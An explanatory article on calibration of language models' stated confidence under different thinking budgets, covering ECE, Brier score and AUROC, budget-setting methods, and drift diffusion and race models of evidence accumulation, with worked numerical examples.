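# Should a language model's stated confidence depend on how much it was allowed to think?

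## What stated confidence, calibration and a thinking budget are

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Many current models write out their working before the final answer. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and models trained to produce it are called reasoning models. The thinking budget is the limit or effort level that a user, developer or experimenter sets for this working, usually counted in tokens. A model can also give a probability that its answer is right, either as a number or in words such as "almost certain". This probability is its stated confidence, and people can use it to decide which answers to check.

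Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, gave trick questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with instructions that allowed different amounts of reasoning. One question was a syllogism whose correct answer is "no". When told to answer directly, the model answered "yes" with a confidence of 1.0. When told to write two or three sentences of reasoning first, it gave the same answer with the same confidence.

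Confidence can also change while the answer stays the same. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, asked the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. They cut off its reasoning trace at successive points and made it answer from what it had written so far. The model correctly answered Cleisthenes every time. Its confidence rose after a passage that supported Cleisthenes, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again after it ruled Pericles out. If its thinking budget had run out while it was considering Pericles, the model would have given the same answer with less confidence than it would have with a slightly larger budget.

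### How a model comes to state a confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence is to ask for it in the same prompt as the answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared four such prompts. The basic one asks for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. Of the other three, one asks for a step-by-step analysis first, one for a confidence at each step, and one for several best guesses with a confidence in each. Yoon and colleagues used a longer instruction: solve the problem, assess the thinking so far, then pick one of ten confidence classes, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Several of the models they tested rarely carried out the assessment, so Yoon and colleagues inserted a sentence into the reasoning trace to force it.

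Other experimenters ask for confidence in a separate turn. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a prompt that shows the model the question, the options and its own earlier answer, then asks for a confidence class with no further reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) describes interrupting the reasoning trace with a sentence, written as if by the model, that asks for its confidence in the partial solution. The replies clustered at the top of the scale, usually in one of the two highest classes, or at 98 or 99 when the prompt asked for a number from 0 to 99. A hundred-step scale can therefore yield very few distinct values.

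The moment of asking matters for a deeper reason, which Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, set out formally. Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ the reasoning trace, $\hat y$ the answer, and let $c$ equal 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A confidence given before thinking and one given after answering estimate different probabilities:

$$p_{\text{question}} = P(c=1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{answer}} = P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat y).$$

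Suppose a model solves a certain problem in six attempts out of ten. Before it thinks, its confidence should be 0.6 on every attempt. After it answers, its confidence should be higher on the six correct attempts and lower on the four incorrect ones, as far as the trace and answer make it possible to tell them apart. The right confidence before thinking is defined only for a given thinking budget, because with a smaller budget the model might solve the problem in only three attempts out of ten.

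Some studies use "confidence" to mean something else. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to guess the confidence level climate scientists had assigned to a statement in an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report. A model can be confident in its guess that the scientists had low confidence, so the study's results are only indirectly relevant to stated confidence.

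### Token probabilities and agreement between samples

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and experimenters with access to these probabilities can use them to measure its confidence without asking the model to state it. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, added up the logarithms of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.85. All the answers in their test were three-digit numbers. Free-text answers are harder to measure this way because different wordings, such as "Cambridge" and "the city of Cambridge", split the probability of the same answer. In reasoning models, the final tokens may do little more than copy an answer already reached in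 the reasoning trace, so they can have high probabilities whether or not the answer is right.

A third quantity comes from asking the same question many times. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, drew ten short answers per question from DeepSeek R1-32B (the same model that answered "Cleisthenes"), and used a second model to group the answers that meant the same thing. If $q_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the spread of the answers is the entropy

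$$H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k .$$

Semantic entropy, $H$, is 0 when all ten answers are identical, 0.50 when eight are Cambridge and two are Oxford, and 0.69 when five are Cambridge and five are Oxford. Computing it used roughly fourteen times as many tokens as a direct answer with a confidence attached.

Agreement measures how concentrated the answers are, not how often they are right. A model may have a persistent error, which is a mistaken belief about a particular question that more thinking repeats instead of averaging away. It can then give the same wrong answer ten times, with an entropy of zero. Stated confidence comes from a single reply, so a model can be highly confident in contradictory answers across replies. Podolak and Verma cite earlier work in which a model gave one answer at 100% confidence in one sample and a different answer to the same question at 95% in the next.

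### Calibration and its measures

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are in fact right. For $n$ answers, write $p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$ and $c_i$ for its correctness, 1 or 0. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives confidence $p$, a share $p$ are right:

$$P(c_i = 1 \mid p_i = p) = p .$$

Ten imaginary answers illustrate all the measures. Five have a confidence of 0.9, and four of these are right. The other five have a confidence of 0.6, and two are right.

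The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} p_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} c_i .$$

Here the gap is 0.75 − 0.60 = +0.15, and a positive gap means the model is overconfident. In a real test, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measured eleven models on six sets of questions and found a mean confidence of 88% but only 79% correct answers, a gap of nine percentage points. Overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out in this average, and the same models were overconfident on the hard sets and underconfident on the easy ones.

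Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents most of this cancelling. It sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, or bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, takes the distance between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these distances with weights for bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

In the example the distances are 0.1 and 0.2, so ECE is 0.15, the same as the gap. If four of the five answers at 0.6 had been right instead of two, the gap would be −0.05 because the low bin would be underconfident, but ECE would still be 0.15.

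The format in which a model must state its confidence can change its ECE substantially. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, Yoon and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.042 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B when it chose its confidence from ten labelled classes, and 0.184 when it gave a bare number. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three formats and concludes that stated confidence is not a stable property of the model. Results at two thinking budgets are comparable only if the prompt for confidence is the same at both.

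ECE has a blind spot, which Finlay and colleagues point out. A model that attaches its average accuracy to every answer has an ECE of zero and gives no hint as to which answers are wrong. In the example, that would mean 0.6 ten times over. The Brier score, the mean squared distance between confidence and correctness, catches this:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} (p_i - c_i)^2 .$$

The original ten answers score 0.225, and the constant 0.6 scores 0.240. Lower is better, so the overconfident answers score slightly better than the perfectly calibrated constant, because their confidences carry some information about which answers are right. A confidence of 50% on everything always scores 0.25. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than 0.25.

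Discrimination, finally, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For $n_R$ right and $n_W$ wrong answers,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\, n_W} \sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} \Bigl( \mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac12 \mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j] \Bigr),$$

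where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The example has six right and four wrong answers, hence 24 pairs. In twelve the right answer has the higher confidence and in ten the two tie, which gives 17/24, or about 0.71. The constant 0.6 gives 0.5, which is chance, and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC does not depend on the level of the confidences, so it can improve while calibration gets worse. Yoon and colleagues removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and asked for the confidence again. On TriviaQA, the model then almost always gave 95% or 65%. AUROC rose from 0.782 to 0.837, but ECE also rose, from 0.042 to 0.109. Both measures can also get worse together. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares confidence before and after solving, and on logic problems it found that the ECE of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.341 to 0.472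 while its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695.

### A lower bound on ECE

ECE can never be smaller than the absolute value of the overconfidence gap. The overall gap is the average of the gaps in the bins, weighted by bin size, and the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values:

$$|\text{gap}| = \Bigl|\sum_{m} \tfrac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)\Bigr|$$

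$$\le \sum_{m} \tfrac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr| = \text{ECE}.$$

The bound holds for any choice of bins, as long as both figures come from the same answers and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the mean confidence in the bin. If a study uses the midpoints of ten equal bins instead, ECE can fall below the bound by at most 0.05.

Hiremath and Hiremath report an ECE of 0.044 and an overconfidence gap of +0.49 for Llama-3.1-8B without reasoning. At least one of these numbers is wrong, because ECE cannot be smaller than the overconfidence gap. The error doesn't affect the syllogism example, which consists of two individual replies, but the study's ECE values cannot support a claim about how calibration changes with the thinking budget.

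### How experimenters set a budget

Some developers let users set a thinking budget, in tokens, for each question. Lacombe and colleagues varied this setting on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens. OpenAI offers named effort levels instead. Mei and colleagues ran its model o3-mini at low, medium and high effort, estimated how many thinking tokens each level corresponds to, and gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet those numbers as budgets. An effort level is less strict than a token cap. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) puts GPT-5 at 0 reasoning tokens on the minimal level and an average of roughly 1,000 per question on the default, though individual questions can use more or fewer.

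An instruction in the prompt is an even looser limit. Hiremath and Hiremath used four, ranging from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. They equate these with about 0, 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens, but their method doesn't enforce those lengths.

Experimenters who run a model on their own machines can control exactly how long it thinks. Jurayj and colleagues used a method that Muennighoff and colleagues introduced with their model s1. If the model produces the marker that ends its thinking before the budget is used up, the software replaces the marker with the word "Wait", and the model continues thinking. Once the budget is used up, the software inserts the marker and the model has to answer. Jurayj and colleagues tested budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens on thirty problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

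Generating one trace and cutting it in several places takes less compute than generating a separate trace for each budget. *ThinkJev* (2026) reads the answer at every budget from a single thought. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) does the same for questions about images and video, with cuts after 0, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. Yoon and colleagues instead cut at tenths of each trace's own length. That is a different experiment, because the place of the cut depends on how long the model went on by itself. The halfway cut comes after 1,500 tokens in a 3,000-token trace and after 200 in a 400-token trace.

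### Imposed stops, chosen stops and early exits

An imposed stop is an end to thinking that is set from outside, regardless of how the reasoning is going. A chosen stop is one the model makes itself by producing the end marker. If every question in a test gets exactly 500 tokens, the length of a trace is no evidence of how hard its question is. If the model ends its own thinking after 500 tokens on one question and 5,000 on another, the lengths may well be evidence about the questions.

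With an ordinary cap, the model chooses where some thoughts end and the cap cuts off the rest. In *S1Arena-MM*, a budget of 2,048 tokens leaves thoughts that end before the cap whole. In tests where the model had to make a series of decisions, up to 92% of thoughts reached the cap. The number 2,048 carries no information about any one question, but a thought being unfinished at that point may carry some, since it shows that the model would have chosen to stop later. Prolonging thoughts with "Wait" makes all lengths equal, which hides this signal from anyone who looks only at length, although the trace still shows where the model first tried to stop.

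An early exit stops the reasoning before its natural end because a monitored signal has met a rule. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) compares several such signals. One is a confidence class that the model gives while thinking. Another is how far the model's provisional answers agree when it is prompted for them repeatedly. The rule is set from outside, but when it applies depends on the reasoning, so an early exit belongs with neither of the other kinds. An early exit can also select answers by their confidence. If thinking ends as soon as confidence passes 0.9, every answer that exits this way has a confidence above 0.9, including those where the number was only briefly too high.

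Budgets also differ in whether the model has any information about the limit. In *S1Arena-MM* the budget does not appear in the prompt, and the cut can fall in the middle of an argument. A budget set by instruction is in the prompt, so the model can respond to it from the first token, for instance by using a shorter method. The two kinds of budget can give different accuracy at the same number of tokens. Confidence stated before thinking can take a disclosed limit into account but not an undisclosed one, however much that limit lowers the chance of success. Confidence stated after a cut can draw on the unfinished trace, though the trace doesn't show how much longer the thinking would have lasted.

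### Calibrated on the whole, wrong at every budget

Suppose a model states 80% confidence in every answer, but gets 70% right on a small thinking budget and 90% right on a large one. If we pool 100 answers from each budget, 160 of the 200 are right, which is 80%, so the pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Yet the model is overconfident by ten points on the small budget and underconfident by ten points on the large one, so its ECE is 0.10 on each. The pooled figure also depends on the mix of budgets. With three small-budget answers for every large-budget one, accuracy falls to 75% and the model looks overconfident, although the model has not changed.

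So "calibrated" can mean two things. Pooled calibration requires $P(c=1 \mid p) = p$ over whatever mixture of budgets the test contains. Calibration within each budget requires

$$P(c=1 \mid p,\ B=b) = p \quad \text{for every budget } b .$$

A model that is calibrated at each budget is also calibrated over all budgets together, but the reverse isn't always true. Someone who always uses one budget needs the model to be calibrated at each budget, because errors at other budgets can cancel the errors at theirs in the overall average without making the confidence they see more accurate.

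Suppose the model now gives 70% confidence on the small budget and 90% on the large one. It is perfectly calibrated within each budget, and the Brier score over all 200 answers improves from 0.16 to 0.15. AUROC within each budget is still 0.5, since every answer has the same confidence. Over the pooled answers it rises to 0.66, entirely because confidence differs between the budgets. A study that pools budgets can therefore overstate how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones at any single budget.

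Confidence in this example should plainly differ between the budgets, but the reason it should differ is still open. More thinking usually changes the trace, and confidence based on the trace will change with it. The harder case is two answers whose traces contain equally good evidence, one reached after 500 tokens and the other after 5,000. Accumulator models, in which a decision-maker adds up noisy evidence over time, make the disagreement precise. On the first view, only the evidence reached should count, so the two answers deserve the same confidence. On the second, the time taken should also count, at least where the model chose when to stop, because slow progress to the same point suggests a harder question. On the third, stated confidence needs correcting against how often answers at each budget have turned out right, whatever the trace contains.

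## First view: only the evidence reached should count

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and both are equally likely beforehand. After five flips that all land heads, the probability that it is the 60% coin is 88%. The probability is the same after 105 flips with 55 heads and 50 tails, because it depends only on how many more heads than tails there are, which is five in both cases.

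On the first view, a language model's confidence should depend only on the evidence it has reached. A larger thinking budget can raise that confidence only by producing more evidence.

The rule for the coin comes from multiplying probabilities. The 60% coin produces a particular sequence of $h$ heads and $k$ tails with probability $0.6^h\,0.4^k$, and the 40% coin produces it with probability $0.4^h\,0.6^k$. Dividing one by the other gives the odds in favour of the 60% coin:

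$$\frac{0.6^h\,0.4^k}{0.4^h\,0.6^k} = 1.5^{\,h-k}.$$

A lead of five gives odds of 7.6 to 1, or 88%, whatever the order of the flips. The reason for stopping doesn't affect the odds either, whether the person planned 105 flips in advance or stopped on reaching a lead of five. When a stopping rule depends only on the flips, the same flips lead to the same decision to stop, whichever coin produced them.

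### Wald's sequential test

The same arithmetic works for any two hypotheses A and B and any series of independent observations $d_1, \dots, d_n$. Howard, Luzardo and Tiganj (2018), in *Evidence accumulation in a Laplace domain decision space*, write it as a running sum:

$$\log\frac{P(A \mid d_1 \dots d_n)}{P(B \mid d_1 \dots d_n)} = \log\frac{P_0(A)}{P_0(B)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(d_i \mid A)}{P(d_i \mid B)} .$$

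The first term on the right is the starting point, which is zero when A and B are equally likely beforehand. Each observation then adds or subtracts an amount that depends on how much better one hypothesis predicts it than the other. Each head adds 0.41, and each tail subtracts 0.41.

The statistician Abraham Wald used such a sum to decide when to stop collecting data in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The investigator keeps observing until the sum rises above an upper limit, and accepts A, or falls below a lower limit, and accepts B. George Barnard developed this sequential test independently at about the same time. According to Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (2006), Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. If someone else fixes the number of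 observations, the best procedure is to choose whichever hypothesis the sum favours at the end.

### The drift diffusion model

Psychologists use a continuous version of Wald's test, the drift diffusion model, to explain how long people take over simple choices and how often they choose correctly. In a typical experiment, a person watches a cloud of dots, some moving together and the rest moving at random, and decides whether the shared movement is to the left or to the right. Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, compares the decision to a tug-of-war, in which evidence for the two answers pulls a running total in opposite directions. The total changes according to

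$$dx = v\,dt + s\,dW, \qquad x(0) = 0 .$$

Here $x$ is the evidence state, which is positive when the evidence so far favours answer A and negative when it favours answer B. Over a short time $dt$, $x$ changes by $dx$. The drift $v$ is the average rate of this change, and it is positive if A is right and negative if B is right. The change also includes random noise $s\,dW$, where $dW$ has mean zero and variance $dt$, and $s$ sets the size of the noise. A large drift means an easy question, though Krajbich notes that drift also reflects the person's ability.

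After time $t$, if nothing has stopped the process, $x$ has a normal distribution with mean $vt$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{t}$. The mean grows faster than the standard deviation, so the longer the process runs, the more likely the sign of $x$ is to indicate the right answer.

The process can end in two ways. In an imposed stop, which Bogacz and colleagues call interrogation, the experimenter demands an answer at a set time. In a chosen stop, the person answers when $x$ first reaches a bound at $+z$ or $-z$.

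### How time drops out of the formula

Suppose the person knows how hard the question is but not which answer is right. The drift is then $+v$ if A is right and $-v$ if B is right, where $v$ is now a known positive number. The normal distribution gives the likelihood of a particular evidence state $x$ at time $t$ under each answer, and the logarithm of their ratio is

$$\log\frac{p(x \mid A, t)}{p(x \mid B, t)} = \frac{(x+vt)^2 - (x-vt)^2}{2s^2t} = \frac{4vtx}{2s^2t} = \frac{2vx}{s^2} .$$

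The $t$ in the numerator cancels the $t$ in the denominator. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that A is right is therefore

$$P(A \mid x, t) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-2vx/s^2)} .$$

With $v = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, an evidence state of 2 gives $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%, at any time. The following table shows the calculation at three times.

| Time | Mean of $x$ if A is right | Mean of $x$ if B is right | Standard deviation | Distance of $x = 2$ from the two means, in standard deviations | Probability of A |
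|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 and 2.5 | 88% |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 and 2 | 88% |
| 16 | 8 | −8 | 4 | 1.5 and 2.5 | 88% |

A state of 2 is more than A predicts on average at time 1 and far less than A predicts at time 16. The odds between A and B are still the same at both times. The shortfall at time 16 doesn't favor B, because a state of 2 is even further from what B predicts.

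The path to that state doesn't matter either. Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions*, point out that under standard assumptions an accumulator's earlier path adds no information once its final state and the time taken are known. When difficulty is also known, the time adds no information either. In the example of the Athenian reformer, the model's confidence in Cleisthenes fell while it considered Pericles, then rose again. If a reasoning trace worked like this accumulator, having considered Pericles would be no reason for the model to end with lower confidence.

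### Deadlines and bounds

A person who must answer at time $t$ does best to choose A if $x$ is positive and B if it is negative. Bogacz and colleagues give the error rate for this rule, and the accuracy follows from it:

$$\text{accuracy at deadline } t = \Phi\!\left(\frac{v\sqrt{t}}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(y)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $y$ standard deviations above its mean. With the same $v$ and $s$ as before, accuracy is 69% at time 1, 84% at time 4 and 98% at time 16. If the person works out the probability of being right from $x$, average confidence is also 69%, 84% and 98%.

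So average confidence should rise with the deadline because evidence states far from zero become more common, but confidence at any given state should stay the same. At time 1, 93% of evidence states lie within 2 of zero, so the person is rarely more than 88% sure. At time 16, only 6% do, and in those cases the person should still be no more than 88% sure, despite having had sixteen times as long.

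With bounds, the person always answers at the same distance from zero, so the accuracy is the known-difficulty formula with $z$ in place of $x$. The average time to reach a bound is

$$\frac{z}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{vz}{s^2}\right).$$

With bounds at $\pm 2$, the person is right 88% of the time and takes 3.0 units on average. A fixed deadline would have to be 5.6 units to give the same accuracy. The bounds save time because each decision ends as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Quick and slow decisions are equally accurate, so knowing how long a decision took still doesn't help predict whether it is right.

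Moving the bounds out to $\pm 4$ raises accuracy to 98% and the average time to 7.7 units. Across the two settings, slower decisions therefore come with higher confidence, although within each setting confidence does not depend on time. Calder-Travis and colleagues warn against confusing these two comparisons, and the same confusion is possible with language models. If a model needs more evidence before it stops at a higher effort level, its answers should take longer and deserve more confidence on average, but it doesn't follow that a long thought deserves more or less confidence than a short one at the same effort level.

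### A race between answers

People report different levels of confidence from one choice to the next, which is a problem for the drift diffusion model as an account of human confidence. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) explains that in the model, a person who always answers at the same bound always has the same evidence, and so should always be equally sure.

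Race models avoid this by giving each answer its own accumulator:

$$dy_A = v_A\,dt + s\,dW_A, \qquad dy_B = v_B\,dt + s\,dW_B .$$

The totals $y_A$ and $y_B$ grow separately, at average rates $v_A$ and $v_B$, and the first to reach a bound $Z$ determines the answer. The winner's total is always $Z$, but the loser's can be anywhere below it. Confidence depends on the winner's lead over the loser, which the psychologist Douglas Vickers called the balance of evidence. *Self-motion perception and sequential decision-making* (Jerjian, Harsch and Fetsch, 2023) illustrates this with two simulated judgements of whether a person is moving left or right. "Right" wins both times, but confidence is lower the second time because the total for "left" is closer to its bound.

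The coin example shows why slow decisions end with small leads. Suppose the person now stops at ten heads or ten tails, whichever comes first. If heads win after 12 flips, there have been two tails, so the lead is eight and the probability that the coin is the 60% one is 96%. If heads win after 19 flips, there have been nine tails, so the lead is one and the probability is 60%. The winning side always has ten, so a longer race means a higher total for the losing side, a smaller lead and lower confidence. The person can work out that confidence from the two totals alone, without tracking the number of flips or the time.

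In *The accumulator model of two-choice discrimination*, Smith and Vickers (1988) derived the predictions of such a race for choices, response times and confidence together. In *Where Does the Balance of Evidence Lie with Respect to Confidence?*, Vickers later reviewed about half a dozen studies that measured accuracy, response time and confidence, and found the balance of evidence the most successful of several proposed bases for confidence. Vickers had a stake in that conclusion, but others have since had success with the model. *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency* (2021) reports that a race model fitted to new data reproduced all the main effects, including faster and more precise responses when people were more confident.

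Bogacz and colleagues show, however, that the race model is not the most efficient way to decide because, unlike several other models with two accumulators, it cannot be reduced to the drift diffusion model. In the coin example, the race to ten takes 15.8 flips on average and identifies the coin correctly 81% of the time, while stopping at a lead of four takes 13.4 flips and is right 84% of the time. The race wastes flips when one side is far ahead but hasn't reached ten, and it stops too soon when the totals are nearly level.

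Recordings from monkeys also count against the race as a description of the brain. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, analysed the activity of neurons in the parietal cortex of two monkeys just before they reported which way dots were moving. Neurons representing the winning answer predicted whether the choice was correct, with an AUROC of 0.72, and did so better than neurons representing the losing answer. If confidence came from the loser's total, the losing answer's neurons should have been the better predictor. The monkeys never reported their confidence, so the result shows what information was available in their neurons, not how confident they felt. It also doesn't affect the arithmetic of the coin, since a lead can be the right basis for confidence even if monkeys don't use it.

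Another possibility is that evidence keeps arriving after the choice. Yeung and Summerfield favour this explanation because people sometimes change their minds after answering, and because they are more confident in right answers than in wrong answers to equally difficult questions. Further evidence tends to support a right answer and count against a wrong one. A defender of the first view can accept this by counting all the evidence the person has reached when they state their confidence, including any that arrived after the answer.

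### The case for ignoring the clock

When difficulty is known, adjusting confidence for time can only make it less accurate. Suppose a person with a late deadline lowers their confidence for an evidence state of 2 from 88% to 75%, because such a long effort should have produced more evidence. Those answers are still right 88% of the time, so the person is underconfident by 13 percentage points.

Confidence based on evidence alone is also calibrated within every budget, not just on average across budgets. A state of 2 means 88% whether the deadline was short or long. The decision-maker doesn't have to know the deadline, which would be convenient for language models whose thinking is cut off without warning. A user could change the budget without a separate correction for each setting, because stated confidence would adjust with the evidence.

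People are less confident in slow decisions, but this doesn't prove that time itself affects confidence. In a race model, confidence falls because the losing option gathers more evidence as time passes. *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time* (Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen, 2014) describes this as the standard position among accumulator models, on which the correlation between confidence and response time is "spurious". The paper rejects that position on the basis of its experiments.

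Few authors hold the whole view. Wald's test and the work of Bogacz and colleagues establish that the running total is the right quantity for choosing between two answers when the difficulty is known, but they don't cover how confident people should say they are. Vickers's balance of evidence is a theory of how people become confident, and it doesn't imply that their confidence is calibrated. Some researchers still use the balance of evidence, but no longer on its own. *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* (2016) describes a race model in which confidence depends on both the winner's lead and the decision time.

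### Known difficulty

All these advantages depend on knowing the drift, $v$. The formula multiplies $x$ by $v$, so the same evidence state gives different confidence at different drifts. A state of 2 gives an 88% chance of being correct at a drift of 0.5, but 73% at a drift of 0.25 and 98% at a drift of 1. A decision-maker who assumes a drift of 0.5 for every question will therefore be overconfident by 15 points on the harder questions that reach this state and underconfident by 10 on the easier ones. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, though a mistaken assumption about difficulty is only one possible cause.

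The race gives some protection. Someone who ran many races to ten with coins of different, unknown biases could learn from experience how often a lead of eight turns out right. A lead of eight always means 12 flips, so knowing the number of flips would add nothing. This works only because the finishing line is fixed and each flip counts for one point. If someone else stops the race early, you can no longer tell from the lead how many flips there were, since a lead of two could come from two flips or from sixteen.

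Psychologists gave up the assumption of a single drift long ago because it predicts that right and wrong answers take equally long. In experiments they rarely do, and wrong answers are typically slower. Krajbich credits Roger Ratcliff with solving the problem in 1978 by letting the drift vary between trials. *Learning optimal decisions with confidence* (Drugowitsch, Mendonça and colleagues, 2019) confirms that confidence at a constant bound stays the same over time only if difficulty is fixed. The researchers leave fixed difficulty out of their analysis because it "rarely if ever occurs in the real world".

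Tests for language models likewise mix easy and hard questions, and nobody tells the model which is which. After 16 units of time, the evidence state will be within 2 of zero on only 6% of questions with a drift of 0.5, but on 36% of questions with a drift of 0.1. A decision-maker who doesn't know the drift therefore has some reason to suspect that a question still in that range is hard, and at a drift of 0.1 an evidence state of 2 means a probability of only 60%.

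## Second view: the time taken should count as well

If a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, five heads in a row are exactly as strong evidence that it favours heads as 55 heads and 50 tails. But if the coin could have any bias, all equally likely beforehand, the probability that it favours heads is 98% after five heads in a row and only 69% after 55 heads and 50 tails. Heads leads by five both times, but if it took 105 flips to reach that lead, the coin is probably close to fair, and a nearly fair coin could easily have produced the same lead for tails.

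On the second view, a language model's confidence should also depend on how long it has spent on a question, because slow progress suggests that the question is hard. The same evidence justifies less confidence on a hard question than on an easy one.

### The formula for unknown difficulty

The drift diffusion model needs only one change, which is to let the drift $v$ differ from question to question. The decision-maker doesn't know the drift for a given question, only that drifts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 1$, about 8% of questions are nearly hopeless, with a drift between −0.1 and 0.1, and about 32% are easy, with a drift above 1 or below −1.

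After time $t$, the decision-maker knows $x$ and $t$ and wants the probability that $v$ is positive. For any given $v$, the evidence state has a normal distribution with mean $vt$ and variance $s^2t$. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the distribution of $v$:

$$p(v \mid x,t)\ \propto\ \exp\!\left(-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-vt)^2}{2s^2t}\right).$$

The exponent is quadratic in $v$, so the result is another normal distribution. Completing the square gives its mean $m$ and standard deviation $d$:

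$$m = \frac{\sigma^2 x}{s^2+\sigma^2 t}, \qquad d = \frac{\sigma s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2 t}} .$$

The probability that $v$ is positive is $\Phi(m/d)$, and therefore

$$P(A \mid x,t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x\,\sigma}{s\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2 t}}\right).$$

When the difficulty was known, $t$ cancelled out, but here it stays in the denominator, so the same evidence supports less confidence when it took longer to accumulate. The table below shows the calculation for an evidence state of 2, with $s = \sigma = 1$.

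| Time | Estimated drift, $m$ | Standard deviation, $d$ | $m/d$ | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 84% |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 75% |

As time passes, the estimate of the drift becomes more precise, which would raise confidence if the estimate stayed the same. But the estimate also moves towards zero, because the same total spread over more time means a slower rate. The estimate shrinks faster than its standard deviation, so confidence falls.

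Calder-Travis and colleagues use a rule of the same form to model human confidence. They divide the evidence for the chosen answer by $\sqrt{1-\gamma+\gamma t}$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how much the drift varies. The example in the table corresponds to $\gamma = 0.5$. If the decision-maker believes the drift never varies, $\gamma$ is 0 and the formula no longer depends on time, as on the first view.

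How much confidence should fall with time therefore depends on the mix of questions. If $\sigma$ is 0.25, nearly all questions are hard, and a state of 2 gives a confidence of 69% at time 1 and 66% at time 8. Slow progress adds little information when the question was already expected to be hard. If $\sigma$ is 4, the same state gives 97% at time 1 and 76% at time 8. When $\sigma$ is very large, the formula approaches $\Phi(x/s\sqrt{t})$, so confidence depends on the evidence divided by the square root of the time. Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch credit this last result to Moreno-Bote in *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models* (2024).

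### Later deadlines, better answers

Suppose an experimenter imposes a deadline and the decision-maker picks whichever answer the evidence favours. The answer is right if $x$ and $v$ have the same sign. Both are normally distributed with mean zero, so the chance of this depends only on their correlation $\rho$, and equals $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. Working out the correlation gives

$$\text{accuracy at deadline } t = \frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left(\frac{\sigma\sqrt t}{s}\right).$$

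With $s = \sigma = 1$, accuracy rises from 75% at time 1 to 83% at time 3 and 89% at time 8. Over the same period, the probability of being correct given an evidence state of 2 falls from 92% to 75%.

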